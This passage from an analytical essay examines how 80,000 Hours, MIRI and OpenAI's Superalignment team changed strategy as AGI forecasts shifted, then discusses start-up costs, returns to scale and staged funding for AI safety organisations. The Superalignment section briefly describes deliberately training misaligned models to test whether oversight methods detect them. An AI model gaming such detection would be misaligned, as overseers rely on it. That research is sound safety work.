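Publishing more episodes could also have reduced the coverage that other causes lost. If the podcast had stayed at 38 episodes a year, giving AI an 80% share would have cut episodes on other causes from 26 to about eight. But in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) said the podcast team was considering three episodes a week. At that rate, a 20% share for other causes would be about 31 episodes a year, more than in 2024.

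80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year before announcing it, according to Chana Messinger, who had recently joined the staff. It had also begun to adjust by 2023, when it restarted a headhunting service that it had paused in January 2021. The service gives employers lists of promising candidates. One reason for restarting it was that transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon, which made programmes with quick results more attractive. The service's network of candidates and the number of suitable jobs had also grown.

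### Should it have founded a new organisation?

Many commenters who took AI risk seriously still disliked the change. One, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a small version of its general careers service and to launch the AGI work under another name. She argued that new groups couldn't quickly replace thirteen years of reputation and search rankings. Another, zdgroff, cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they wouldn't have joined if it hadn't focused on the cause they cared about most. A student organiser at the University of Chicago expected to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for career advice.

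Cody Fenwick, replying for 80,000 Hours, said the organisation had considered a separate website for AI and might still create one, but first had to decide how to use its existing staff, website and connections. His colleague Arden Koehler added that the change was urgent and setting up a new organisation would take a lot of time and work, and that a new site would have to build an audience from nothing. She also thought an organisation that doesn't favour any cause in advance should tell its readers which problem it considers most pressing.

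These are good reasons not to move the AI work to a new organisation. If AGI might arrive in five years, taking two of them to build an audience would use up too much of the time left. They are weaker reasons against doing the opposite, as another commenter suggested, and having someone else take over the general careers work. That work is less urgent, so a slow start would do less harm. But it would still have needed money and staff, and 80,000 Hours wanted its own staff to work on AI.

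Other organisations could fill part of the gap. Bowerman named Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers. Some commenters wanted more notice, so that these groups could hire before 80,000 Hours withdrew. A few months' warning would have delayed the AI work very little, since staff could have started on it in the meantime.

### Deciding in advance when to reverse

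The announcement set a fairly high threshold for changing course again. 80,000 Hours planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing, such as new information about the likely path of AI, but it didn't list any. One reader proposed that it commit publicly to returning to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030.

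A commitment like this would help people outside 80,000 Hours plan, as well as reassure them. Suppose Probably Good is deciding whether to hire three more advisers. The new advisers could soon be competing with a much larger organisation if 80,000 Hours might return to general advice at any time. But if 80,000 Hours has promised not to return unless certain events occur, Probably Good can estimate how long the gap in general advice will last.

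Choosing the condition for reversing a change of strategy is the hard part. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, reported that the Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. If 80,000 Hours had promised to reverse its change after a slip of two years, it would have had to do so by January 2026, when short timelines were already coming back into favour. Requiring the slip to last for a year would have made a mistaken reversal less likely, but it would also have slowed the response to a real change.

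Investment is easier to measure, and a large fall would be hard to dispute. Wiblin later put spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion, far above a threshold of, for example, $200 billion. But if a benchmark were checked only in 2030, nearly five years after the change, the old articles would be out of date and many of the people who knew the other fields would have left.

An organisation could avoid some of these problems by promising to reverse its strategy in stages. If forecasts moved much later, 80,000 Hours could raise the share of podcast episodes on other subjects from 20% to 40%, and hire writers for other fields only if forecasts stayed late. It would lose less if the first signal turned out to be wrong. Such promises would be most useful for the parts of the strategy that depend on timelines, since slower AI progress doesn't necessarily make AI a less important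 problem than pandemics.

80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have adopted specific conditions for changing its strategy. In its May 2026 strategy, it said that it would change its work if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it didn't name any event that would change its mind about that (80,000 Hours, 2026).

### Two changes of mood in 18 months

Soon after 80,000 Hours committed itself, the forecasts moved later and then earlier, and it changed its wording in response. Through January 2026, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) referred to AGI by 2030, but it now refers to AGI within the next decade. A footnote explains that 80,000 Hours still considers 2030 plausible but thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

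The mood then changed again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called his January video possibly the worst-timed thing he had ever published. By July he had shortened his own timeline by about a year, mainly because useful AI agents had arrived sooner than he expected, AI companies' revenue had grown quickly, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. He still thought AGI might take until the mid-2030s.

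Neither change altered the organisation's course. 80,000 Hours kept hiring in the slower period, reaching 50 staff, and its May 2026 strategy kept the focus on AI. This makes sense because it had chosen between AI and other causes, and had not bet everything on AGI by 2030. If AGI comes in 2034, most of its audience will still have time to change careers and reason to work on AI. Its advice also still covers a range of dates. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* describes an interview in which Todd sets out scenarios from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline.

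A change from 2030 to 2060 would be a much better test of whether 80,000 Hours is willing to reverse.

### Early results for 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours' published results look good but are weak evidence about whether it was right to narrow its focus. The first long video from its new channel, about *AI 2027*, had 5.1 million views by the time of the 2025 review. People had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material that year as in all of 2024. But most of the growth came from video, and 80,000 Hours had decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, so it might have had much of this success without narrowing its focus. It also acknowledged that the review was more positive than a longer one would have been.

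The job board seems to have held up. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 employers for its half-year update and learned of about 181 more people who had found jobs through the board. Employers' median satisfaction was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024, although they were receiving more weak applications. The board missed its target for clicks on job listings at the end of 2025 because its team was busy with a new personalised service.

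These figures don't show how many people moved into AI work because of the change, or how many would otherwise have gone into other fields. The loss to other fields could be large, since 59% of respondents to a 2024 survey of effective altruists said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved. It will take years to appear, because many of those affected are still students.

### MIRI gives up on research coming first

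MIRI began in 2000 and spent most of the next two decades on theoretical research into how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy would come first, public communication second and research third. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until scientists understood it far better.

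Shorter timelines were only part of the reason MIRI changed strategy. By the end of 2020, when many forecasters still thought advanced AI was decades away, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the main research directions they started in 2017 had largely failed. In announcing the change, Bourgon combined the two concerns, saying that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding in time unless policy first gave researchers longer to do it.

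It matters whether an institute changed strategy mainly because of shorter timelines or because of doubts about its research. Suppose an institute thinks its research has a 40% chance of having enough time and, if it does, a 40% chance of succeeding, which makes the overall chance 16%. Later it lowers the chance of having enough time to 20% and the chance of succeeding to 10%, so the overall chance falls to 2%. The shorter timelines account for a halving, and the doubts about the research for a further fourfold drop. If timelines then returned to their old length, the overall chance would rise only to 4%, and the institute would have little reason to go back to its old strategy.

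MIRI also had a more hopeful reason to change. After ChatGPT's release, politicians and the public were much more willing to discuss extinction from AI than its leaders had expected. Policy work had gained leverage, in the sense used for funders, while research had lost it. Both shifts would have favoured a move towards policy even if nobody's timeline had changed.

MIRI's change of strategy took more than a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called for a worldwide halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023. MIRI announced the new strategy ten months later and then built a team to study how countries could enforce and verify a halt. It combined the old and new strategies for a few months, until most of its theoretical researchers left in mid-2024 to continue their work independently.

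MIRI's best-known product since then is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, which became a bestseller in September 2025. Governments haven't agreed to the halt the book calls for, but opinion inside the industry has moved in MIRI's direction. Wiblin reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind wanted the world to develop the ability to coordinate a pause. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for an international effort to manage the speed of development.

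It is hard to say how much of this MIRI caused. Employees may have changed their minds mainly because of what they saw their own systems do. The ability to pause is still far short of MIRI's goal, which is for governments to actually stop AI development.

### OpenAI's four-year promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They thought that AI far more capable than humans might arrive within the decade, and set themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

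The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher and then run it at a very large scale. The team would first need ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check. It would then examine the trained system's internal workings and test the whole method by deliberately training misaligned models to see if the method detected them.

In December 2023 the team published some useful early experiments in which a weak model, GPT-2, supervised a much stronger one, GPT-4. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2, but did not do as well as it could have if trained on correct answers. OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers.

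The team lasted a little over ten months of its four years, which would have ended in July 2027. In November 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in removing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests.

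We can learn little from this case about whether the four-year plan was right, because OpenAI abandoned it less than a quarter of the way through. The case shows how much a programme with a deadline depends on the organisation that hosts it.

OpenAI's promise was vague about how much computing power the team would have each year. Read literally, it covered a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Wiblin says the world's available computing power for AI is tripling every year. If OpenAI's grew at that rate, the promised amount would fall from 20% of its total to about 7% after one year and 0.25% after four. If OpenAI had instead promised 20% of each year's total, the team's computing power would have grown with the company's.

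A team with a deadline also needs its resources on time. If it receives only a quarter of its planned computing power in the first year, it can still reach the planned total by getting 25% extra in each of the other three years. But early results determine which later experiments are worth running, so the extra won't fully make up for the delay. The host therefore has to promise an amount of computing power for each quarter and say who can overrule product managers when they want the same chips. That person also has to keep that authority. At OpenAI, Sutskever, one of the programme's two leaders, had just lost a struggle with the chief executive.

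A foundation can set aside money for a four-year programme in a separate account, but a company that is short of chips for its products has a reason every day to take back its promise.

### Which of them could have moved by degrees?

Computing power was the easiest of these resources to divide. OpenAI could have given the team 5% at first and more as it hired people, although some experiments need a large amount at once. Even the full 20% it promised would have left most of OpenAI's resources where they were, so for the company it was a large reallocation. It looked like a pivot because OpenAI announced a single target with a date. Smaller commitments would have been easier to check each quarter, but OpenAI could have broken those too.

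MIRI had more trouble dividing its work between strategies. A specialist in mathematical logic can't easily become a policy adviser, so changing strategy meant replacing many of its staff. Its public position was even harder to divide, because MIRI could employ both researchers and campaigners, but a call for a worldwide halt would commit the whole organisation.

Both nonprofits could divide their budgets more easily than their messages, including the message on 80,000 Hours' front page. They could have shifted staff time gradually, and 80,000 Hours did shift some of it that way. A funder that mostly gives grants has less need to choose one message, so these two cases are a weak reason for it to change strategy all at once.

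### Why pivots are easier to find than gradual changes

These three cases are well known because the organisations announced them. Few organisations publicly announce moving 5% of their staff. When 80,000 Hours restarted headhunting, partly because of shorter timelines, it explained the reasons about two years later, in a few sentences of a review that covered many other updates. By contrast, its narrower focus got its own announcement and a very long public argument.

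Public announcements could make pivots look much more common than they are. Suppose 100 organisations respond to shorter timelines, and ten of them pivot while 90 adjust gradually. If nine of the ten pivots lead to a public announcement, but only nine of the 90 gradual changes do, someone who reads all the announcements will find 18 changes and conclude that half of organisations pivot, when only one in ten did.

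Announcements can also make a change look more abrupt than it was. 80,000 Hours had discussed its decision for over a year before announcing it, and MIRI had lost faith in its main research three years before it made policy its priority. During such a period, an organisation may already be changing whom it hires and what it works on.

Failed changes of strategy are also more likely to be recorded if they were announced publicly. OpenAI had publicly promised its Superalignment team four years and a share of the company's computing power, so outsiders could see that the team had ended early. If another company had quietly moved a few researchers to the same problem and moved them back ten months later, outsiders would probably never have known.

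## What research organisations cost to start and how returns change with size

The fixed cost of starting an AI safety organisation ranges from less than one full-time salary to millions of dollars for researchers and computing power.

### Grants from thousands to $160 million

The largest recent start-up grant went to Resolution, formerly called Sequent, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on the theory and testing of AI alignment. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. The table compares this grant with others that Coefficient Giving described in 2026, and with two much smaller examples of start-up funding from *Regranting in 2026*, a post about letting individuals give away other donors' money.

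| Organisation | Money | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | A new alignment research organisation |
| Institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10 million at first | Drawing top mathematicians into AI safety |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million across two years | Expanding a technical safety lab |
| Epoch AI | $68 million across three years | Roughly tripling a group that tracks AI progress |
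| Apollo Research | $335,000 from August to December 2023 | Part of the first year of an eight-person lab |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000 over a year from September 2023 | More of the founder's time |

Redwood and Epoch already existed, so their grants of about $35 million and $23 million a year show what it costs to expand a proven group. The amounts for the other four groups are closer to start-up costs. Apollo's $335,000 was probably only part of its budget, since eight people at $150,000 a year each would cost $500,000 over five months. ChinaTalk, which covers China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year while its founder supported himself by consulting. It now has five full-time staff. Groups that started this small and failed are less likely to appear in a post that argues for small grants.

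Resolution's $160 million is far more than the minimum cost of starting an alignment group, and it also pays for growth. Resolution wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, according to FutureSearch's machine-generated *AI safety grant donor forecasts*.

### What a new group pays for before it has results

Salaries are the main cost for most groups. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists engineering jobs at one grantmaking organisation that pay $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Resolution says it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, though it can't match the equity that AI companies offer. Most of the salary bill grows with the number of staff. The only salaries that count as start-up costs are those paid to the founders and first few hires in the months before they have results to show.

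Compute costs also grow mostly with the amount of work. Resolution plans to buy AI reasoning and run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs, and a lab can rent the chips for this by the hour. But each experiment has a minimum size. If answering a question takes a $3 million training run, a lab can't answer two thirds of it with $2 million. Projects that have to train a model near the frontier may cost more than any safety nonprofit can pay, and they then depend on an AI company, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

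Management costs rise in steps. Even a group of three needs a legal entity, payroll and someone to recruit people. It can then add several researchers before it needs another manager.

Hiring takes time as well as money. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, but building the team could take two years. If the staff grew steadily from 10 to 60 over those two years, they would do 70 person-years of work, compared with 120 for a team that had 60 people from the start. When timelines are short, losing those 50 person-years may be the biggest drawback of starting a new organisation.

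The budgets below are rough guesses at what a new policy group and a new lab would each spend before their first useful results. They assume each person costs $200,000 a year in the policy group and $400,000 in the lab.

| Cost | Policy group, first six months | Experimental lab, first nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $300,000 for three people | $2.1 million for seven people |
| Compute | Almost nothing | $2 million |
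| Legal work, office and recruiting | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $4.5 million |

These totals fit the funding ranges for Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's call for new AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea, $2 million to $20 million to build on it, and $20 million to over $200 million to expand.

The difference between the two budgets matters a lot to a small funder. Under the square-root model of fixed costs, a funder with $10 million could open two such policy groups, one for short timelines and one for long, unless it gave one scenario a probability above 83%, but it should never open two such labs. Once either kind of group exists, the funder can cut the group's budget gradually, at least until the group can no longer keep a director and enough researchers to make good use of the director.

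### Larger grants in academic science

Nobody has measured how the output of AI safety organisations changes with their size. The best available studies are about university researchers.

Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the grants and publications of 374 Canadian researchers over four years. They estimated a slope for each measure of success. A slope of 1 means researchers with twice the money had twice the output, and a slope of 0.4 means they had about 32% more output. In the constant-eta formula, eta is 1 minus the slope.

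| Measure | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Nearly all the slopes are below 1, and funding never explained more than 28% of the differences between researchers. Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher with twice the average grant to two with average grants. The pair produced 20% more highly cited papers. The better-funded researcher's best paper got 14% fewer citations, on average, than the pair's best paper, because two people have two chances to do something exceptional.

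Some of the data fit a minimum viable grant better than steadily diminishing returns. In animal biology, funding below about $25,000 a year made little visible difference to the number of papers, and above that level the slope was 0.98. In chemistry the break came at about $16,000, and the slope above it was 1.12. Fortin and Currie judged these breaks by eye and had too few researchers in their sample to be sure of them.

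A more serious problem with applying their results to new organisations is that the grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities paid the professors. Suppose a professor costs a university $150,000 a year and has a $30,000 grant. With a slope of 0.6, doubling the grant raises output by about 52% but raises the total cost by only 17%. A funder supporting people who already have salaries and laboratories can reasonably prefer many small grants, but one that has to pay for everything may do better to give each senior researcher more support.

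Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, measured a group's size by its people rather than its grants. They surveyed British group leaders in the life sciences and received 398 usable replies. The average group had about seven people, including the leader, and had published 22 papers in five years. The slope between group size and papers was 0.57, which looks like strongly diminishing returns.

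But the larger groups didn't seem to be less efficient. A straight line fitted the data about as well as any curve, with roughly 10 papers for a group with only a leader and another 1.9 for each person added. The slope was low because each group had one leader, who accounted for about as many papers as five other members. Fourteen people would publish about 43 papers in two groups, compared with about 35 under one leader.

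Cook and colleagues conclude that a funder should pay for more leaders unless other staff cost less than a fifth as much as leaders. This assumes that more good leaders are available. If none are, a funder can still raise an existing group's output by about 53% by expanding it from six members to twelve. AI safety funders may be closer to this second situation, because they can find junior researchers more easily than people able to lead them.

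Other studies found similar results using different measures. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) found that concentrating money on an elite brought diminishing returns in papers and citations. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that researchers with larger grants started more new topics, but that the smallest grants produced the most new topics for the money. Kenna and Berche, in *Managing research quality*, propose a model in which the quality of a group's research rises in proportion to its size and then levels off, because large groups tend to break into smaller ones.

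Research output may depend much more on who the researcher is than on how much money they get. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. They used the answers to estimate how productive the professors believed themselves to be. By this measure, professors at the 90th percentile within a major field were about 52 times as productive as those at the 10th. Moving existing money and duties to the right people could raise total output by about 160%.

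These figures come from hypothetical choices, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as upper limits. Even if the true difference is ten times smaller, choosing the right researcher matters far more than choosing between one large grant and two small ones. But publications, past grants and other visible features barely predicted which researchers had too much money or too little. Fortin and Currie similarly found that researchers whose grants grew didn't publish more afterward, on average, so reviewers hadn't picked people who were about to become more productive.

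### The dispute over small teams

A well-known finding about team size seems to support funding many small groups. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) analysed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. They scored a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. Single authors were as likely as five-person teams to write one of the most cited papers, but 72% more likely to write one of the most disruptive. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when they compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject matter.

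The 2019 version, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covered more than 65 million works. Evans concluded that funders should act like venture capitalists and support many small, separate efforts, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams score lower on disruption mostly because of how the score works. Larger teams cite more references, which makes it more likely that a later paper will cite one of them and lower the score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were about as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They got the same result with a new score that considers one reference at a time.

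Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that the new score rates almost everything important as disruptive. The old score classed 107 of 511 Nobel Prize-winning papers as developing earlier work, and the new score reclassified 106 of those as disruptive. One of these reported a condensate of sodium atoms soon after another group had made the first with rubidium, so it clearly extended earlier work. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams were still more likely to write papers that strongly developed earlier work.

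That result supports only half of the original claim, because the reply doesn't make the same comparison for strongly disruptive papers. Large teams could write more of both the strongly developmental and the strongly disruptive papers. Neither score is a good enough reason for a funder to choose a particular team size.

Even if the 2017 result holds, it has two limits. It was least consistent in computing and engineering, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and the database covered only journals. Also, small teams funded by major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this might be because reviewers were cautious or because teams had to follow a plan the funder had approved. Small grants with strict plans may therefore lose the advantage that made small teams attractive.

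### What carries over to AI safety

The trends in these studies can't be extrapolated to a grant as large as Redwood's new one, which is worth about 1,400 times as much per year as the $25,000 level at which returns seemed to change in animal biology. Papers and citations are also poor measures of output for groups that mainly produce safety tests or advice for governments.

The findings about people are more likely to carry over. A lab with thousands of chips still depends on a few people who can choose good research questions, and its funder still has trouble recognising them in advance. The minimum size of the work is larger, though. Ten small grants might support ten theorists, but none of them could pay for an experiment that costs as much as all ten together.

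Shared facilities are the best argument for increasing returns. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that telescopes, supercomputers and large databases serve many scientists, and that groups below a critical mass may miss the exchanges that lead to new ideas. Resolution similarly argues for bringing researchers from several related areas into close contact. An AI safety group that builds a good testing tool pays for it once, and its value grows with each other group that uses it.

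A field can also have increasing returns even if its individual organisations don't. Coefficient Giving compares AI with aviation, which has both certification authorities and incident investigators. Investigators do more good when an authority can act on what they find, so funding one makes the other more useful. A funder that judged each organisation on its own might turn down both.

The strongest evidence for diminishing returns is the shortage of people who can start and lead this work. Coefficient Giving calls top talent the bottleneck. EA Funds thinks organisations are scarcer than money and that good founders are hard to find. Some apparent growth is also just people moving between organisations. According to FutureSearch, Resolution's founders came from the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a smaller alignment nonprofit that has since merged into Resolution. If 20 of Resolution's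 first 60 staff would otherwise have done equally good safety research elsewhere, the field gains 40 researchers, and the cost of each additional one is 50% higher than it looks.

As a lab grows, returns probably increase until it is large enough to run its first useful experiment, then stay fairly steady while its leaders have time to supervise more people. They diminish once nobody can find a leader for the next team. Shared tools and compute can delay that point by helping the field's existing leaders.

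### Paying for an organisation in stages

A funder has to start a whole organisation, but it can commit the money in stages, paying for the first fifth of the work and then deciding whether to continue. Venture capitalists have long invested this way. In a 1995 study of 794 venture-backed companies, the economist Paul Gompers found that investors checked on companies more often in industries with more research and fewer physical assets, where a failed company leaves little to sell. Companies that went public had received more rounds of funding than the others. AI safety groups resemble the companies that investors checked on most often, since their main assets are people and ideas.

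Suppose a new lab costs $20 million, and one founding team in four will succeed. With $80 million, a funder can pay for four labs in full and expect one success. Alternatively, it can give each team $2 million for a one-year trial and the other $18 million only if the trial goes well. If the trials always identify the teams that will succeed, each success costs $26 million on average, and $80 million buys about three.

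Real trials are less reliable. If half of the weak teams also pass, each success costs $53 million and the same budget buys about 1.5 successes. The trial may also delay the lab by a year. If there is a 30% chance that AI arrives during that year and the lab's work comes too late, the expected number of useful successes falls to about 1.06, barely more than paying for everything at once would produce.

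The calculation also assumes that the funder can find more than four teams. If it can't, staging saves $27 million but produces no extra successes and delays the one success it does produce. Staging is most useful when money is scarce and founders are plentiful, roughly the opposite of how Coefficient Giving describes AI safety in 2026. This helps to explain why it gave Resolution so much at the start, as does the fact that an experienced team with a clear plan has less to prove in a trial.

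Coefficient Giving tries to keep the stages of Project Tailwind short. It tells founders they can apply for the next level of funding within three months if one of their ideas is working, without waiting for the first grant to run out. For a funder that expects AI within a few years, a three-month trial has much of the benefit of a one-year trial with a quarter of the delay.

Large funders often leave the first stage to others, because a small grant can take nearly as much staff time to assess as a big one. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving's grants for AI and other catastrophic risks averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, and Manifund's own averaged about $40,000. EA Funds says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a service that offers $5,000 to $50,000 and aims to decide within weeks.

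Incubators help founders find partners and test a plan before anyone has to pay for a full organisation. Catalyze Impact has done this for AI safety groups such as Luthien, which works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. The British research agency ARIA ran a programme with the nonprofit Convergent Research that selected five founding teams from nearly 100 applications for a six-month residency. The teams' ideas include hardware for governing AI.

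### Organisations with an end date

Convergent Research also sets up focused research organisations, which build one tool or dataset and then close or hand it on. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2025), its leaders say these organisations usually have 10 to 30 full-time staff and a budget of $20–50 million for three to seven years. An organisation with 20 staff that spends $35 million over five years spends $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. Convergent Research has raised almost $400 million for nearly a dozen of these organisations since 2021. One of them, the Lean FRO, develops software for checking mathematical proofs, which mathematicians and AI companies now use.

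An end date makes it easier for a funder to change its mind about timelines. If the evidence has changed after four years, the funder can decline to start a similar project, without having to close anything. But even the shortest of these terms is three years, which is too long for someone who thinks AI will probably arrive before 2029.

Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science* describes these organisations as working toward measurable technical milestones set in advance. Marblestone and colleagues began with fixed milestones like those in American defence research contracts, but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. They now keep the overall goal fixed, revise the near-term goals several times a year, and set points at which to decide whether the project should continue.

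Start-ups have simpler tests, such as revenue, users or a new round of investment. A group studying AI alignment has none of these, so its funder needs to judge the research itself. A target such as "publish four papers by June" is easy to check, but it could lead the group to choose easy papers. A more useful question is what the group would have to learn in the next six months for the original plan to still make sense.

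Marblestone and colleagues also found it especially hard to raise money halfway through a project. They therefore try to secure as much of the budget as possible upfront, though they would like some projects to start with just enough money to test whether a full-sized organisation is practical. These two aims conflict unless the trial's funder has already set aside money for the full-sized organisation.

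### What staging costs the staff

Staged funding moves some of the funder's risk onto the people a research group wants to hire. If a group must renew its grant every year and has an 80% chance each time, it has only a 64% chance of being able to pay its staff in the third year. A student might accept that, but these groups most need senior researchers, who might well refuse if they would have to leave a secure job at an AI company or if their visa depended on the new job.

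Founders face the same problem earlier. EA Funds points out that starting an organisation usually means months of uncertain fundraising when the alternative is a safe job, and that reliable early money would lead more people to try. Strict funding stages may put off the best teams, so the odds of success in the trial example depend partly on the funder's terms.

Staff also depend on the funder still having the money. If much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI, as Chen suspects, a crash could stop the later payments to many organisations in the same year, and their staff would all be looking for other jobs in the field at once.

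A funder can protect staff and still keep most of the benefits of releasing money in stages. Resolution's conditions apply to one third of its money and concern hiring and compute, so if it misses them, it will probably have to grow more slowly rather than dismiss its current researchers. A funder that needs the option to close a group can promise severance pay. Six months' pay for 20 people who earn $300,000 a year would cost $3 million, and the funder would owe it only if the group closed.
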